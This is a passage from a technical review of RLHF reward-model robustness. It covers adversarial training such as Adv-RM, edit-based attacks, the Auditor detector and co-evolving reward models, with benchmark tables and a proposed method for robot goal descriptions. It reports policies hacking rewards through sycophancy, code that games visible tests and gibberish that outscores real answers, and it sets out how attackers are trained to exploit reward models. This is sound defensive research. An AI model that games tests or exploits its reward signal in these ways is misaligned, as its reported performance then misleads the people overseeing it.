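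AUROC for telling correct from incorrect solutions rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two mathematics benchmarks that supplied training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. Accuracy on pairs of chat answers rose from 68.2% to 70.5%.

Nath and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on the contrastive reward model solved 1.7 percentage points more problems, on average, than those trained on an ordinary one. The starting policy solved 43.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 43.4% after training on the ordinary reward model and 45.1% after training on the contrastive one. These problems have known answers, so measuring the gain doesn't require another model to judge the solutions. The researchers think the gain may be small because they trained their reward model on another language model's solutions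 rather than the policy's own.

### Rankings and trained policies

Four of these studies trained policies, including those by Liu and colleagues and Nath and colleagues. Shen and colleagues trained chatbots by reinforcement learning and report that the more consistent reward model led to more useful responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO on training data filtered by reward score. They detected no difference between policies trained on data filtered by raw scores and those trained on data filtered after subtracting each prompt's average score. Srivastava and colleagues and Lu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and selected among a fixed model's answers, so their policies could not learn to exploit the reward.

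Liu and colleagues' training was also a limited test, because DPO used a fixed set of five answers per prompt. If the policy drifted towards a new kind of answer that the reward model overrated, DPO would not reward it. PPO does reward such answers, so Nath and colleagues' experiment was more demanding, although it covered only mathematics. Nath and colleagues did not retrain the reward model on the new policy's answers, and suggest doing so as a next step.

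## Adversarial training of reward models in RLHF

A developer can train a separate policy to exploit a reward model, in order to look for the model's errors before the real policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* does this with a method called Adv-RM, which resembles the proposed loop but generates bad answers instead of false descriptions.

### Finding answers that two models disagree about

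A high score doesn't prove that an answer is bad, so the attack needs some other sign of quality. Adv-RM uses a second reward model:

1. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary chat model. It has to write answers that the target reward model scores above a threshold and the second model scores as low as possible.
2. Keep only the answers that pass the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
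3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the attacker's answer as the rejected one.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model in the same way.

For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

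where $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers, and $C$ is large enough that missing the threshold never pays. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so the attacker gains much more by lowering the second score than by raising the first. At $\lambda=10$, an answer with scores of 1 and −2 earns 21, while an answer that both models score at 2 earns −18.

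The filter in step 2 requires $r_1-\lambda r_2$ to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's answers. About one ordinary answer in 40 would pass if the values followed a normal distribution. A synthetic test, in which a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, supports keeping only extreme cases. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70).

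The other parts of the attack also matter. In the same test, 93% of attacks on the training prompts met a strict standard, with the target scoring them above average and the stand-in scoring them near the bottom. That share fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and 0% without the threshold.

### What the attacks found

The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The table shows how often a judge preferred the ordinary answer when the reward model scored the adversarial answer higher.

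| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People judged 50 pairs for each target. They found that a policy simply trained for too long against the same reward models produced a successful attack only 18% to 24% of the time, so the directed search helped a great deal.

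The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that even entirely meaningless text can outscore good answers on a top-ranked reward model.

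The 24% in the middle row shows the risk of relying on a model to check attacks. An attack counted as successful only if Llama 405B preferred the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation, and the researchers suspect that the attacks fooled it as well. Whatever the reason for the low figure, a developer who had relied on Llama 405B to confirm bad answers would have discarded most of the ones that people recognised.

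These exploits are all obviously bad answers, such as one with nonsense in the middle. The video of the upper drawer is more like a fluent, relevant answer with one fact wrong. Adv-RM's results are therefore stronger evidence about strange behaviour than about near misses such as the wrong drawer.

### Training policies on the repaired model

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked, so the researchers stopped and used the new reward model for RLHF. They say in the introduction that training could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking, but in the results section they give a range of two to three times. These were short runs, since ordinary RLHF did best after about 80 steps on the same real preference data.

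In the synthetic test, the repaired reward model improved the policy's best result only slightly. Most of the benefit came later in training, when quality held up instead of falling. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from the repair, but knowing this requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which would make the reward model mostly unnecessary.

The comparison with RRM is probably the most useful result for the proposed loop. RRM, which used randomly borrowed answers, was a strong baseline, but training was clearly more stable with Adv-RM. The robot studies did not compare adversarial negatives with random ones. Adv-RM raised RewardBench accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an offline test would barely have shown the improvement.

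The final policies got worse when the training data contained more than about 1,000 attacks, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. A generator of goal descriptions could cause the same problem if it kept reusing one successful trick.

Adv-RM with two rounds takes three times as many GPU hours as ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF takes 224 GPU hours, 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round of Adv-RM trains one more attacking policy and one more reward model, which adds another 224 hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

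### Errors that both models share

The researchers acknowledge that Adv-RM misses a bad answer if both reward models rate it highly. The attacker's reward even steers it away from such answers, as the score of −18 in the example shows. This weakness is serious when the two models have similar training. In the synthetic test they differed only in their random seed, so any bias in the preference data would probably appear in both.

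Reward models for robots also share errors, as Robometer and RoboReward 8B did with the drawers. If a developer attacked one and used the other as the second model, the attacker would gain little by opening the wrong drawer.

If the second model gives a good answer a low score, Adv-RM labels that answer as rejected, which is a false negative. People did not find the adversarial answer worse in 17% of the pairs for the 70B target and 21% for the 340B target, though some of those were presumably ties. The risk should rise as the target improves, because a smaller share of the remaining disagreements between the two models will come from the target's errors. The same trend increases the share of true paraphrases in the proposed loop.

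### Editing answers instead of writing new ones

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) make adversarial examples by altering existing texts. They apply the same methods to document retrievers, rerankers and reward models, since all three assign scores that an attacker would like to raise. One method makes small random edits, such as deleting a letter or swapping two words. Another, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to find word fragments whose replacement would raise the score. A third inserts an unrelated sentence.

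For a reward model, each edited answer $\tilde y$ adds a penalty to the loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The penalty applies only when the edit raises the score. A missing letter rarely improves an answer, so nobody has to judge whether the edited answer is good.

The same penalty would limit the harm from false negatives, which here are true paraphrases of a goal treated as negatives. If "pull out the top drawer" scored 0.02 above "open the upper drawer" for the same video, the penalty would remove that lead and then stop, whereas InfoNCE would keep pushing the two scores apart. But the penalty would also stop at equal scores for "open the middle drawer", which is false, so it would not teach the model to reject near misses.

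Tamber and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the text unchanged and shifts the embeddings of its words in the direction that most increases the loss. Their combined training uses all four methods. To test the reward models, they edited rejected answers up to 512 times and counted how often an edited answer scored higher than the preferred one. They also counted how often inserting a sentence raised a good answer's score. The table gives these success rates in percent, so lower is better except in the last column.

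| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

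A language model generated the plausible word swaps, and no training method included them. They still succeeded almost every time, although after combined training they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. The limit of 512 edits is generous, so success rates could stay high even if the training helped. The results suggest that protection against one kind of edit carries over only partly to another, much as training on one kind of false caption did little for half-true ones. A description generator that only swaps nouns would probably leave other mistakes uncorrected.

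The researchers then used the reward models for RLHF on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two strengths of KL penalty. A language model judge preferred the policy trained on the combined reward model in 46% of comparisons and the policy trained on the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%. The difference is small but statistically significant. Policies trained on the combined model also stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

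Tamber and colleagues take the lower divergence as a sign of less reward hacking. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a policy may also stay close to its starting point when the reward gives it less useful signal to learn from. Even the policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat the starting model, by 55.5% to 39.2% with the weaker penalty. Any hacking in these runs had not yet outweighed the benefits of training.

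Stronger adversarial training gave the reward model a higher loss on ordinary held-out data than no adversarial training, but the policies trained on it were as good as those from the medium-strength version. A developer choosing between reward models by held-out loss would have rejected the strongly trained one.

### Lowering suspicious rewards

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector to monitor the reward model instead of repairing it. The detector, called the Auditor, estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good from the reward model's internal representation of it, the list of numbers that the last layer converts into a score. An attacking policy, the Hacker, is trained to get a high score while keeping the Auditor's estimate high. The two train against each other, and the Auditor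 also trains on old answers that it once misjudged, so that it continues to detect them.

Some of the Hacker's answers are good, so the method has to select which ones to use as negatives. It gives each answer a suspicion score $S=(1-C)\,G$, computed using the preferred and rejected answers already in the data for that prompt. $G$ is the Hacker's lead over the preferred answer, divided by the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. $C$ is the cosine, in representation space, between the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's and the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

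Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, the Hacker's answer improves on the rejected answer in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and $S$ is 0.2. If $C$ is 0.2, the high score comes from something else, and $S$ is 1.6.

When the final policy trains, its reward is the original score multiplied by the square or cube of the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. In a test on answers with similarly high scores, this probability averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring those averages would leave a genuine answer with 79% of its original score and an exploit with 4%. The multiplication only makes sense if scores are positive, since it would raise a negative score towards zero.

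Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation. A sycophantic model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The others were needlessly long summaries and code that games visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the last column is the share of problems solved on tests the model had not been shown:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Gamed tests | Problems solved |
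|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM roughly halved the increase in sycophancy that ordinary RLHF caused, while the Auditor removed nearly all of it. The researchers attribute Adv-RM's weaker result to a blind spot shared by its two reward models, which both learned from data with the same biases. Sycophantic answers are fluent and on topic, so they resemble the wrong-drawer case more closely than answers with missing punctuation do.

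The fourth row matters most for the proposed loop because it retrains the reward model on the same attacks that the Auditor learned from. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weaker results to retraining being a one-time repair, while the Auditor works throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen by then. A more likely reason is that the Auditor had faced an opponent that kept adapting to it, whereas the reward model got only one round of retraining. Several rounds would have tested retraining more fairly.

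Filtering the negatives also helped. When the Auditor treated every answer from the Hacker as an exploit, gamed tests rose from 18.4% to 27.9%. This is a milder form of the problem AGILE had when it labelled all of a policy's states as failures.

The Auditor's accuracy is unclear. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers of either kind, but also that its average AUROC was 0.82. A detector with such low error rates would have an AUROC above 0.9, so the figures must come from different sets of answers. The Auditor also generalised unevenly. When trained on sycophancy, it halved the length of summaries but reduced gamed tests only from 61% to 48%.

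An Auditor could detect that a robot moved the wrong drawer only if the reward model's internal representation encodes which drawer moved and which one was named in the instruction. Nobody has checked whether Robometer's representation encodes both.

*HARVE* (2026) uses internal representations more directly. It identifies directions associated with hacking from a small set of matched good and hacked answers, then removes them from the vector that the last layer uses to compute the score. This made eight reward models more robust without any training, and it worked better than fine-tuning them. If the method also worked for robots, a few staged failures might be enough to remove a known error.

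### Updating the reward model during policy training

Adv-RM and the Auditor both finish learning before the final policy starts training. Other methods keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a reward model learns to tell a strong model's answers from those of a smaller model that is learning to imitate it. When the reward model was frozen, the smaller model was exploiting it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the two trained together, the researchers saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

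However, a reward model trained only on the latest answers can start to overrate old kinds of bad answers again, because these disappear from the training data once the policy stops producing them. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) therefore filled half of each batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The reward model's accuracy on new answers then fell below chance once instead of six times, and the policies' results improved by 1 to 2 percentage points. The proposed loop should likewise keep old videos of the policy opening the upper drawer, with "open the middle drawer" as a negative description, after the policy has stopped opening the upper drawer.

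Updating the reward model without other safeguards may only delay its exploitation. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator on a learned reward. With a frozen reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. When the reward model was updated on the generator's latest videos, with no other safeguard, the videos still became nearly static. The motion measure had fallen below 20 by step 450 or step 750, depending on the learning rate.

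The full version of CoRe keeps generated videos close to good real ones and gives the reward model poor real videos as additional negatives. Su and colleagues argue that without these negatives, the reward model could learn to recognise generated video instead of good video, much as the document retriever learned to recognise machine-written text. At step 600, the full version scored 87 for movement, although image quality was still somewhat below the starting generator's. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses the simpler arrangement for pictures, with reference images as good examples and generated images as bad ones.

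All of these methods compare the policy's output with an outside source, such as a stronger model's answers or real video. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses no new labels. At each step, the reward model treats the answers it scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones. It also receives the policy's internal states as input. The length-controlled win rate of a Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, or to 31.0% without the internal states.

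In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had less success with pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which left their reward model's average accuracy at about 76%. They argue that when the two answers are equally good, such a pair forces the model to separate them by superficial differences. This does the same kind of harm as a false negative. Their own method discards answers whose scores are close to the model's expected score for the prompt, and raised accuracy to 77.3% with the better of two policies.

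Labels from the reward model's own scores can't correct its confident errors. If the model scores a wrong example highest, that example becomes the preferred one, and the next update makes the mistake worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other can settle into shared errors, and recommends preference data from outside or an adversarial opponent.

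Some recent work adapts the text, as the proposed loop would. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a generator writes scoring criteria while a policy writes answers, and a judge model scores every answer by every set of criteria. The generator gets a higher reward when its criteria separate the answers, so the criteria should become finer as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the policy and the criteria in alternating phases and keeps a small judge frozen. The criteria state what to look for, and neither system trains its judge on false ones. A robot version might produce the criterion "the middle drawer is open and the upper one is shut", but a judge that confuses the drawers could not apply it.

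### Attacks on answers compared with attacks on descriptions

The table compares Adv-RM with the proposed loop for goal descriptions.

| | Adv-RM | Adversarial goal descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The answer, for a fixed prompt | The description, for a fixed recording |
| What marks an example as bad | A low score from a second reward model | A person, a checking model or a simulator |
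| Source of false negatives | Good answers that the second model underrates | True paraphrases that the checker misses |
| Coverage | Whatever the attacker can learn to write, except errors that both models share | Behaviour the policy has already shown, in any wording |
| Cost | Three times ordinary RLHF, for two rounds | Language model calls, checks and retraining, with no attacker to train; nobody has measured the total |
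| Exploitation during policy training | Hacking began two to three times later | No known measurement |

The difference in the first row has the largest consequences. Adv-RM's training can penalise a bonus that an answer earns regardless of the prompt, but InfoNCE over descriptions cannot penalise the equivalent bonus for a video. Adv-RM also searches for behaviour that nobody has recorded yet, while a description generator can only use behaviour that the policy has already shown.

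Adversarial descriptions take less time and labour to produce than attacking policies, at least for robots, because each attacking policy needs its own training run. On a physical robot, that could mean thousands of attempts, most of them deliberate failures, with someone resetting the test setup after each one.

In simulation, a developer could have the advantages of both. The attacker would receive Robometer's score for "open the middle drawer" only while that drawer was closed in the simulator. Replacing the second reward model with the simulator would remove the shared blind spot and nearly all of the false negatives. Each successful attack would be a behaviour negative with a reliable label, and a generator could write false descriptions of the same video. Luo and colleagues' policies learned to open the upper drawer even though they weren't rewarded for failure, so an attacker should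 find this exploit quickly.
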